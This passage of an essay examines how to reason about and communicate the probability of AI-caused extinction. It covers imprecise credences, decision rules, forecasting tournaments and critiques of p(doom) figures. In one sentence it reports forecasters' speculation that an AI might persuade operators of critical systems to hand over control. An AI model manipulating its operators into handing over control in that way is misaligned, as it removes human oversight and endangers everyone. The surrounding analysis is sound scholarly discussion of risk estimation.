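The choices may not be reasonable, and some experiments have found them to be rarer than the literature usually assumes. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explain them as a habit that is sensible in ordinary life but misapplied in the experiment. A stranger who offers you a bet on an unknown urn may well have filled it, so it makes sense to avoid the colour he could have left out. Someone with precise credences could have the same suspicion. If they are right, the choices are better evidence of how people respond to someone they don't trust than of how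 they respond to ignorance.

### Sweetening

The philosopher Mark Kaplan distinguishes being indifferent between two options from being undecided between them. The die test can be used to tell these apart. The woman has no preference between winning a prize if doom happens and winning it if a hundred-sided die shows 50 or less. If the die won on 51 or less instead, a person whose credence was exactly 50% would prefer the die. The woman would still have no preference, nor would she have one at 60 or 40, so the test gives a range for her rather than the single number it was meant to find.

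A sceptic can say that the person taking the test can't detect small differences in her own confidence. That explains why she has no preference when the die is at 51, but it gets less convincing as the die improves to 60 and then 70. Still, the test shows only that she lacks a definite preference, not that a better reasoner with the same evidence would lack one too.

### Choosing without an average

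If the government in the earlier example shares her range, proceeding with superhuman AI is worth anywhere from −88 to +8 units, and holding back is worth 0. The government can't average the values for proceeding, because the range doesn't assign them weights, but it can use several other decision rules.

| Rule | Comparison | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Best worst case | −88 against 0 | Hold back |
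| Smallest possible regret | 88 for proceeding, 8 for holding back | Hold back |
| Any option that is best under some probability in the set | Proceeding is best from 10% to 16.7%, holding back from 16.7% to 90% | Either |
| Weighted mix of best and worst case | +8 and −88 against 0 | Proceed only if the best case gets over 91.7% of the weight |

The worst-case rule can be very cautious because it depends only on the unfavourable end of the range. A government whose range was 1 to 17 percent would also hold back, since proceeding is worth −0.4 at 17 percent, even though it is worth +18.8 at 1 percent.

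Levi's permissive rule allows either option here, though he adds further conditions that depend on the person's values. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, starts from a slightly looser rule called maximality, which excludes an option only if a particular alternative beats it under every probability in the set. The two rules can give different answers when there are three options. Suppose the third is a half-measure worth +1 at 10% and −31 at 90%, with its value falling in a straight line between them. Proceeding doesn't beat it at 90%, and holding back doesn't beat it at 10%, so maximality allows it. But at every probability at least one of the other two is better, so Levi's rule excludes it. Neither rule helps much with the original choice, because both permit either option, and a government deciding whether to build superhuman AI will need some other reason to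 pick one.

For the mixed rule, let $w$ be the weight on the best case. Proceeding is better when

$$8w-88(1-w)>0$$

or when $w$ is above 88/96. This is the same eleven twelfths that a person averaging over 10% and 90% needed to put on the lower figure, but it now measures boldness instead of belief. Suppose someone gives the best case a weight of 25%. A ticket that pays $100 if doom happens is worth $30 to her, and so is one that pays $100 if it doesn't. Together they pay $100 for certain, yet she values them separately at $60. A person with a precise credence would always get $100.

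If $w$ is one half, the gap disappears and she bets exactly like someone whose p(doom) is 50%. Elga objects that using the midpoint makes the range pointless. If the evidence is too vague to determine a probability, it would be odd for it to determine a ticket's fair price to the penny.

### Elga's pair of bets

Elga argues that the looser rules are no better. Suppose your range for rain tomorrow is 10 to 80 percent. Someone offers you bet A, which loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, and then bet B, which wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. You know in advance that both bets are coming and that you'll learn nothing in between. Anyone with a precise credence takes at least one, because A has a positive expected value if the chance of rain is below 60 percent, and B does if it is above 40 percent. Across your range, A's expected value runs from −$5 to $12.50 and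 B's from −$7.50 to $10, so the looser rules allow you to judge each bet by its worst case and refuse both. Elga thinks this can't be rational, because taking both guarantees you $5.

A government could do the same with AI. It might reject a safety programme because the risk may be small, and then, because the risk may be large, reject an investment that pays off only if the risk is small. It could end up worse off than if it had funded both, whether the risk turned out to be small or large.

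An obvious answer is to consider the bets together. Taking both beats taking neither at every probability, so every rule in the table excludes refusing both. Under the worst-case rule, you plan to take both, since either bet alone could lose money. You then have to stick to the plan. Elga replies that when you're offered bet B, the money at stake is the same as if nobody had offered you bet A. If you care only about money, and you could reasonably refuse B on its own, it is hard to see why you can't refuse it now. He also considers letting your range shrink to 60 to 80 percent when you refuse A, so that you'd have to accept B. But if your choices can change your probabilities in this way, putting on a raincoat could make you more confident of rain.

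Defenders disagree about how much to concede. Jake Chandler, and separately Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, pointed out that one rule for imprecise credences does forbid refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele think that rule gives strange results elsewhere, and that a rule can legitimately permit refusing both bets without requiring it. They add that Elga's reasoning, if it worked, would also prove that any two goods can be ranked, such as a career in music and one in law, which seems too strong. I think the bets do show that someone who keeps a range has to look ahead and remember her earlier choices, whereas someone with a single number can judge each bet on its own. That is a disadvantage of keeping a range, though governments have to plan ahead anyway.

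### When learning makes a belief vaguer

In Roger White's objection, your range for some claim is 10 to 90 percent, and a friend knows whether the claim is true. She writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side, and paints over the markings so you can't tell which side is heads. She tosses the coin, and it lands with the claim face up. Before you looked, your credence in heads was exactly 50 percent. Now you know that the coin landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it's false, so your credence in heads has spread to a range of 10 to 90 percent, an effect called dilation.

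The same thing would have happened if the denial had landed face up, so you knew before looking that your belief would become vague. White thinks you should already have had the belief you were certain to end up with. It also seems wrong that a statement you know so little about can be evidence of how a fair coin landed.

Picturing the range as a committee resolves most of this. A member who gives the claim 10% will give heads 10% if the claim lands face up and 90% if the denial does. She thinks the two results are equally likely, so her credences after the toss average 50%, which matches her credence before it. Both results leave you with the same range for heads, but the order of the members within it is reversed from one result to the other. Each member also learns something about the coin from the result, unless she gave the claim exactly 50%. A group of people with different opinions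 about the claim would likewise all start at 50% for heads and end up disagreeing, without anyone having made a mistake.

In practice, keeping the range can still lead you to refuse free information. Suppose you can bet on heads, winning $15 or losing $10. Before you look at the coin, the bet is worth $2.50. Afterwards it is worth somewhere between −$7.50 and $12.50, and if you go by the worst case, you refuse it. You would therefore pay up to $2.50 not to look. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse on average for a person with precise credences, and Bradley and Steele argue that part of this result also holds for ranges. But someone who goes by the worst case could still have a reason to avoid a safety test whose result she wouldn't know how to interpret, which is worrying if she is responsible for AI policy.

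### The ends of the range

If the evidence can't favour 37% over 38%, it presumably can't favour a range of 10 to 90% over one of 8 to 93% either. Using a set of possible ranges wouldn't solve this, because the set would have its own arbitrary edges, and so would a set of those sets, without end. Jon Williamson concludes that it's best to stop at a single probability.

DiGiovanni admits that two arbitrary numbers look no better than one. He answers that the belief itself is vague, and that a range is a rough model of it that leaves out less than a single number would. He says that having to make some choices arbitrarily doesn't mean you have to make all of them that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly compares a model of belief to a model of the tides, which has to include the moon but can leave out Venus, because a model should be only as complicated as its purpose requires.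 Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, says that if a friend told you the chance of rain tomorrow was 0.50496847, you'd think she was being silly. Most people would, but someone who believes in precise credences can reply that the silly part is claiming to know your own credence to eight digits.

Moving the ends of the range often makes no difference. If the range for doom were 5 to 95 percent or 15 to 85 percent, the worst-case rule would still have the government hold back and the permissive rule would still allow both options, though the weight required by the mixed rule would be 87% for the wider range and 98% for the narrower one. The ends matter more when both options are risky. Suppose, as before, that holding back also carries some risk of doom. If the top of the range for that risk is 85%, the worst case for holding back is −85, which is better than the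 −88 for proceeding. If the top is 90%, the worst case is −90 and the worst-case rule switches to proceeding, even though nobody can judge such risks to within five points.

The width of the range also affects how much a person can learn. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, objects to giving a claim the whole range from 0 to 100 percent when you have no evidence about it, partly because this can make learning impossible. Ordinary evidence doesn't move the members at 0% and 100%, so the range never narrows. A range of 10 to 90 percent can shift, but slowly. If all the members agree on how strongly some evidence counts against doom, it divides their odds by the same amount. Bringing the member at 90% below the break-even of 16.7% means dividing the odds by more than 45, which takes the member at 10% down to about 0.25%. For someone with a precise credence of 50%, dividing by a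 little over five is enough. So a person who keeps a wide range and wants all of it below the break-even before she'll support building the AI needs very strong evidence of safety.

### DiGiovanni against the best guess

DiGiovanni is less interested in p(doom) than in whether particular actions raise or lower it. His main example is working for a pause in AI development. A pause might give safety researchers time to catch up. It might also come too early for them to learn much, or mainly restrain careful companies while careless ones carry on. Suppose someone who has considered all this thinks a pause could do anything from cutting the risk by three percentage points to raising it by two. If doom is 120 units worse than survival, a pause is worth between +3.6 and −2.4 units. Under maximality, she may campaign for it, campaign against it or do neither.

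DiGiovanni imagines that the number of people who have signed an open letter for a pause rises from 34,000 to 40,000. This slight evidence in favour would settle the matter for anyone who was exactly balanced, but someone who has no idea whether a pause helps would still have no idea. More research may not help either, because the answer may depend on questions that nobody can resolve. DiGiovanni claims only that our beliefs about a pause could be like this, and that no rule of rationality would then require us to settle on a best guess.

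He also rejects the advice to weight the parts of a range by instinct. If you can't weigh the arguments, he says, you often can't judge between ways of weighing them either. You might still name a figure if forced, but you can treat "my instinct is 45%" as one more piece of evidence and keep the range.

Instinct is sometimes more informative than DiGiovanni allows. Gregory Lewis, who recommended giving precise estimates and stating how resilient they are, points out that people's precise forecasts on difficult geopolitical questions beat chance, so a rough number can contain information. DiGiovanni replies that declining to give a number isn't the same as picking one at random, and that success in geopolitics may not carry over to the far future. He quotes Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of expert predictions fell towards chance about five years ahead, and 2040 is more than thirteen years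 away. A forecasting contest would struggle to settle the disagreement, because no rule that grades a range with a single number can guarantee that honest forecasters get the best expected score, as the Brier score does for precise forecasts.

One commenter on the essay said that when you must choose between two options, your best guess is what matters. Another suggested treating the problem as an ethical one, by giving less weight to expected value and more to duties or other moral views when a recommendation depends on shaky probabilities. DiGiovanni prefers to keep beliefs and ethics separate, but his practical advice is similar. If the range permits several options, he thinks you should choose between them for other reasons, such as a duty not to cause harm.

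DiGiovanni has since argued more broadly that we are unaware of most of the possible consequences of our actions. As PhilEvents' *CFP* summarises the argument, someone who cares equally about everyone affected, however distant, has no justified verdict on which of two actions does more good. A competition for critiques of the argument drew 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that first prize went to Elliott Thornley, one of the two philosophers who want governments to rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The judges didn't award a separate prize of up to $50,000. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so the results aren't an independent verdict on his argument. One entrant, dan.pandori (2026), in *The Learning Trap*, used simulated agents to test whether best guessers do better, because dan.pandori thought the debate over that question had stalled at an exchange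 of intuitions. DiGiovanni had already objected to comparisons of this kind, because choosing the problems on which the agents compete requires a view about which problems resemble the real ones.

His argument is strongest for effects over millions of years. Whether doom comes by 2040 is a narrower question, with a deadline and some evidence about timelines, so a person may have usable weights for it even if she has none for the long-run effects of a pause.

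### Whether a choice reveals a belief

The government has to choose even if the woman suspends judgement indefinitely. Nate Soares, whom DiGiovanni quotes, says that every decision is a bet of sorts, and that waiting for more information is part of the bet. If the government proceeds, it acts as though p(doom) were below 16.7%. If its decisions were consistent, an observer who saw enough of them at different stakes could narrow the implied figure to a range of a few percentage points.

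Defenders of ranges accept the arithmetic but deny that anyone has to believe the implied figure. The government may have held back because it thinks nobody should gamble with other people's lives without asking them, and it might have done the same at 5%. Kaplan argues that if someone makes you name a number and you say 0.8, you may have had no reason to choose that number.

The answer depends partly on what a credence is. In the simplest version of the view held by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed the modern theory of subjective probability, your credence in a claim is the odds at which you'd take either side of a bet on it. On that view, anyone who would settle on such odds has a precise credence, even if she says she has only a range. Alternatively, a credence is a state of mind that helps explain how people talk, reason and bet. Someone can then have betting odds without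 a matching belief, and her odds only summarise the choices she'd make. Philosophers haven't settled which view is right. A government that holds back has revealed a p(doom) above 16.7% if the betting view is correct, but otherwise it may not have a p(doom) at all.

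## Whether the numbers are too arbitrary to use

Defenders of ranges think the evidence about doom is too thin to support a single probability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further. In their July 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that governments should not base policy on any estimate of this kind. They don't mind if academics forecast extinction or if companies use such forecasts privately. They seem to stand by the essay, since their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, still listed it among its foundational essays in August 2026.

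### No past cases and no theory

If two academics announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would take the number seriously without evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor know of three ways a forecaster can convince a sceptic: pointing to past cases, calculating from a theory, or relying on personal judgement. They think all three fail for AI extinction.

Insurers predict a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, a set statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different set might change the estimate by 20%, a difference insurers can tolerate. Reference classes are harder to choose for political events. No country had left the euro by 2015, but Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit could also count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI doom, people have tried using the extinction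 of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence of whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid strike large enough to threaten civilisation, but astronomers have records of thousands of small impacts, which show how quickly the frequency falls as the size rises. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is to estimate how much computation a human brain does and assume that human-level AI will need about as much. Even if that assumption were right, it would only help predict when such AI will arrive, not whether people could control it.

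Some people conclude that a unique event can't have a probability at all, which is harder to defend. Marginal Revolution's *Allegedly Unique Events* (2019) asks whether they really believe that nuclear war was no more likely during the Cuban Missile Crisis than just afterwards, when Washington and Moscow had a hotline and a test ban treaty. Tetlock has suggested testing the claim by collecting the events that clever people call unique and seeing how well forecasters predict them.

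Scott Alexander makes a similar case in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, might give a 17% chance that Congress impeaches Joe Biden. Nobody can rerun a presidency, but events the team gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader who used the team's numbers would do better than one who picked numbers at random. He says anyone who still objects to the word "probability" can call the number a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way.

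Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities. They object that nobody has shown that forecasters can predict extinction as well as Samotsvety predicts impeachments. Alexander only partly answers this objection. He accepts that people hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about a Mars landing or an impeachment, but he thinks they know some relevant facts, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world and that AI is more likely to than a new way of cracking walnuts. A number expresses someone's judgment of such facts more clearly than "a little likely" would. That is a good reason to let people state a number, but two people can weigh the same facts and arrive at 1% and 50%.

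### Why the guesses differ so much

Scribner reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put p(doom) at 99.99%. LeCun put it at about 0.01%. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament also disagreed. A quarter of the AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures that are indistinguishable from zero on the institute's graph. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer. For example, forecasters suggested that an AI might talk the operators of critical systems into handing over control, or accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

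titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* gives the fullest explanation of the spread. One reason is that a guess at the probability of extinction can be wrong by any factor, because the probability has no lower limit above zero. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania, by contrast, knows that it's between ten thousand and a few billion, so even a terrible guess can't be more than about 100,000 times too high or too low.

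Misplaced humility can also inflate an estimate. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about supervolcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. Anyone who says 5% for AI doom only because 1% would sound overconfident is making Ed's mistake. It's less clear that someone with an argument for 5% is making the same mistake, because geologists can correct Ed's guess using a long record of eruptions, and there is no such record for superintelligence.

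People's estimates also move towards whatever number they saw last. In one experiment, participants gave higher estimates of how many African countries were in the United Nations after a roulette wheel had landed on a high number. titotal suspects that this explains much of the gap between the public's answers in percentages and in odds. For extinction from AI, the median was 2% in percentages and 1 in 30 million in odds. For extinction from any cause, it was 5% and 1 in 15 million. (titotal's summary mistakenly compares the 5% for any cause with the 1 in 30 million for AI.) The same tendency can turn one prominent person's guess into a consensus, as other people's estimates move towards it.

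More data wouldn't necessarily help. titotal takes the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, which follow a regular curve, and extends the curve to human extinction. This gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this figure very seriously, because the attacks cover three orders of magnitude in deaths and the extension covers another seven. If the curve bent downwards very slightly, the answer could be a thousand times lower. Extrapolating from small AI disasters to large ones has the same problem and a worse one, because the small disasters involve present AI and the large ones would probably involve something much more capable.

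titotal concludes that the estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. The journalist Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, is blunter and calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She wrote the piece after Hubinger's post, although she shortens his deadline from ten years to 2030.

One problem with a percentage is that it doesn't show how much evidence is behind it, so Lewis wants people to state an estimate's resilience as well. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, doesn't see this as a fault, because a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and anyone who wants to know about the evidence can ask.

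*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) suggests asking how much evidence supports a probability estimate. Lohn imagines a six-sided die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so the "Belief" in a star is 1/6. The three hidden faces could also have stars, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. Someone who guesses from the visible faces might call the probability 1/3. Similarly, an expert who gives doom 25% could have complete evidence, a quarter of it pointing to doom. Or she could be ignorant about 99.6% of the question, with evidence worth 0.1% for doom and 0.3% against.

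Lohn gets 25% in the second case by leaving the ignorance out of the calculation. Dividing it evenly between doom and survival would be just as natural and would give about 50%. His method therefore still has an arbitrary step, but it shows a policymaker how much of the answer depends on it. If a 25% estimate comes almost entirely from ignorance, that is a reason to pay for research, whereas strong evidence for the same estimate may be a reason to act now.

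### Whether anyone can identify a good forecaster

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show who is good at judging very small risks, so even an excellent one may not justify trusting a forecaster's unexplained estimate of such a risk. In their thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. F is the better forecaster, but for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, they would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score.

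To see where the hundred million comes from, call G's floor $\varepsilon$. The two forecasters differ only on the fraction $\varepsilon$ of events whose true probability is below the floor. Averaged over all events, F's advantage in the logarithmic score is about

$$\int_0^{\varepsilon}\left[p\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}\right]dp\approx\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}$$

which is 0.000025 for a floor of 1%. Luck typically moves the score on a single forecast by about 0.5, or 20,000 times as much. The number of forecasts needed to overcome the luck grows with $1/\varepsilon^4$, and for a floor of 1% that is a hundred million. (The authors leave out the constants. Including them gives about two billion.)

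This number is so large mostly because F and G forecast *different* events and so have separate luck. If they forecast the same events, their scores are identical on 99% of them and most of the luck cancels out. F then needs only about 100,000 events. Roughly 1,000 of these have a true probability below 1%, and the rest don't affect the comparison, so a test made up entirely of rare events could need only about 1,000.

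Even 1,000 rare events is a lot, and a forecaster's record on elections and wars can't show whether their 1% for doom should have been one in a million. But the argument is weak when people disagree as much as they do about p(doom). Suppose two people forecast a series of similar dangers, and every case ends safely. The table shows how many cases it takes before the results favour the lower forecast by at least 20 to 1.

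| The two forecasts | Safe outcomes needed |
|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 2 |
| 50% and 10% | 6 |
| 10% and 1% | 32 |
| 1% and one in a million | 299 |

If the true risk is 10%, a forecaster who says 10% has a 97% chance of outscoring one who says 90% after only three cases. Comparable cases could therefore quickly settle the large disagreements about doom, but we have none, because each would have to be a civilisation that had built superhuman AI. This is the problem of the missing reference class again, so the scoring argument adds less to the charge of arbitrariness than the figure of a hundred million suggests.

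Narayanan and Kapoor make that point better with an example. If someone with a superb record of forecasting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe her, because skill at forecasting one doesn't imply skill at forecasting the other. For questions about the distant future, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters have to predict one another's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think this solves the problem, and they expect it to work less well next time because forecasters can start from the medians already published.

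### What the tournament's short-term forecasts showed

Some of the tournament's questions had early deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. The table gives the probabilities that forecasters assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved. The first three are results on benchmarks that test competition mathematics, knowledge across many subjects and comprehension of long texts.

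| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depend on how quickly language models improved, and treating them as one result lowers the ratio to about 3 to 1. The forecasters didn't underestimate all new technology. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to be capturing at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually were.

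Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. This gives little support to Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that any weight we put on the tournament's estimates of extinction should go to the superforecasters', which they based on past research finding that superforecasters do better than experts in a subject. A sample of educated members of the public did so badly that their typical score would have been around the third percentile in the tournament, so the results don't support Shendruk's claim that experts' guesses are no better than yours or mine, at least for forecasts over a few years. But individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend will continue.

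The institute had hoped to learn whether accurate forecasters are more or less worried about extinction. The correlations between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risks were all close to zero. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that we can't yet use track records to decide whose p(doom) to believe. It also means that people with low estimates can't claim to be the better forecasters. More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

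### Whether the guesses are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, which makes it easier for them to believe it might end the world. The hobbyist forecasting community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extinction. They also claim that scoring rules reward a forecaster for reporting the top of her range, but this is wrong because the best number to report is the mean.

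Some biases lower estimates. titotal mentions normalcy bias, the tendency to expect the future to resemble the present, and the habit of avoiding information that might be distressing. The tournament's forecasts of AI progress also erred toward too little change. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a note that they find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive. They set those reasons aside because they think the burden of proof falls on people who give high estimates, since such estimates are used to argue for restricting others' freedom. That may be a fair rule about who has to justify a policy, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

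Aryeh Englander raised a related problem in a comment on the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to *increase* existential risk. Englander asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts about existential risk are so unreliable. He accepted their advice that governments should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also do some good if the risk is high. He didn't claim that uncertainty favours restrictions.

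The authors promised to defend their claim about restrictions in a later essay, and their arguments may be good. But those arguments would be about how AI companies and governments behave, not based on a reference class. People who expect doom have arguments of that kind too, and a reader who weighs one set has to weigh the other.

### Reasons that the public can examine

The last part of the charge would hold even if some forecasters were very good. Narayanan and Kapoor think a liberal government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Suppose it bans companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. A business that depends on such models is entitled to ask why, and "an expert says 10%" doesn't answer the question. The government would have to give the reasons for the 10%, which it can only get from the expert.

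This is a good reason to reject figures that come without an explanation, but the business can dispute a chain of premises like Carlsmith's, which was published with a reason for each number. The principle also applies to a government that does nothing. If it lets companies build superhuman AI, it exposes everyone to whatever risk there is because it believes the risk is small enough, and reasonable people reject that belief too. So the demand for public reasons isn't enough to settle whether to allow or restrict AI.

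Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the numbers help policymakers even as a way of expressing concern. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use "techno-optimist" for someone about a thousand times less worried. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears, and that leaving out the numbers would be simpler.

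But Khan's remark puzzled people only because she gave a number. If she had said she was fairly optimistic, nobody would have noticed how differently she was using the word. In a talk reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Tetlock said that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%. He argued that eminent experts have little incentive to be more exact, because the best they can do in a forecasting contest is tie and they risk losing status if they are wrong.

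Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends using these numbers in policy and thinks much of their value comes from watching them change. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, newspapers and politicians disagreed about whether it would. The Metaculus forecast was 34% on 15 December 2021 and 45% on 28 January, then jumped to 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion. This is only one example, on a question with a near deadline, and anyone picking an example afterwards would pick a success. Still, it shows that a government could see the estimated risk rising in a regularly updated forecast, which it couldn't see in a pile of conflicting articles.

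Another of her examples shows that putting numbers on beliefs can expose contradictions, though she may not have intended it to. Someone puts the risk of doom at one in a million, and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, this person would raise their estimate of doom to one in a thousand. These numbers contradict one another, because a 1% chance of a one in a thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Nobody could have found the mistake if the person had only said that they'd be more worried after a big cyberattack.

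Hickman also thinks that the exact distribution of p(doom) figures matters less to policymakers than finding out which events would come before a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor might accept much of that, since they support forecasts of AI milestones, but they warn that the milestones need careful definitions. In 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would match human intelligence by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little, because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams.

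Harford worries that even an accurate number can distract people from the question that matters. He describes planners at a large mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. They may have got the total right, but they hadn't thought seriously about whether people would do that computing on mainframes or on laptops and games consoles, which mattered far more to the company. A government that knew p(doom) was exactly 10%, but had no idea how doom might happen, would be in much the same position.

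Harford asks whether exchanging figures starts serious conversations or replaces them, and it can do either. Two people who say 5% and 50% learn very little unless they go on to find the premise they disagree about. Shendruk has a similar worry, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, such as the more than 1,600 cases in a public database of AI incidents. Such talk may well have that effect, but it would do so even if the figures were accurate.

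### A checklist for a stated figure

Six questions cover most of what a listener needs to know about somebody's p(doom). The table applies them to Hubinger's figure of more than 10%.

| Ask about | What a useful answer includes | Hubinger's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Extinction, disempowerment or something else, and which causes count | AI kills all humans |
| Date | The year by which it happens | About September 2036 |
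| Condition | Whether the figure assumes that someone builds superhuman AI, and what precautions it allows for | None stated, though his worry is about AI that emerges once AI systems build their own successors |
| Method | A chain of premises, a survey, deference to other people or a gut feeling | Not given with the figure |
| Weights | How likely each part of the range is, and how strong the evidence is for and against | A lower bound only |
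| What would change it | A possible event or finding, and how far the figure would move | Not given with the figure |

Lohn wants policymakers to ask the two questions about evidence in the fifth row whenever they ask for a probability. If the outcome, date or condition is missing, nobody can convert the figure to one for 2040 or compare it with anyone else's. A figure without the other three items can still be an honest report of what someone believes, but it gives a listener who doesn't already trust that person very little reason to believe it.
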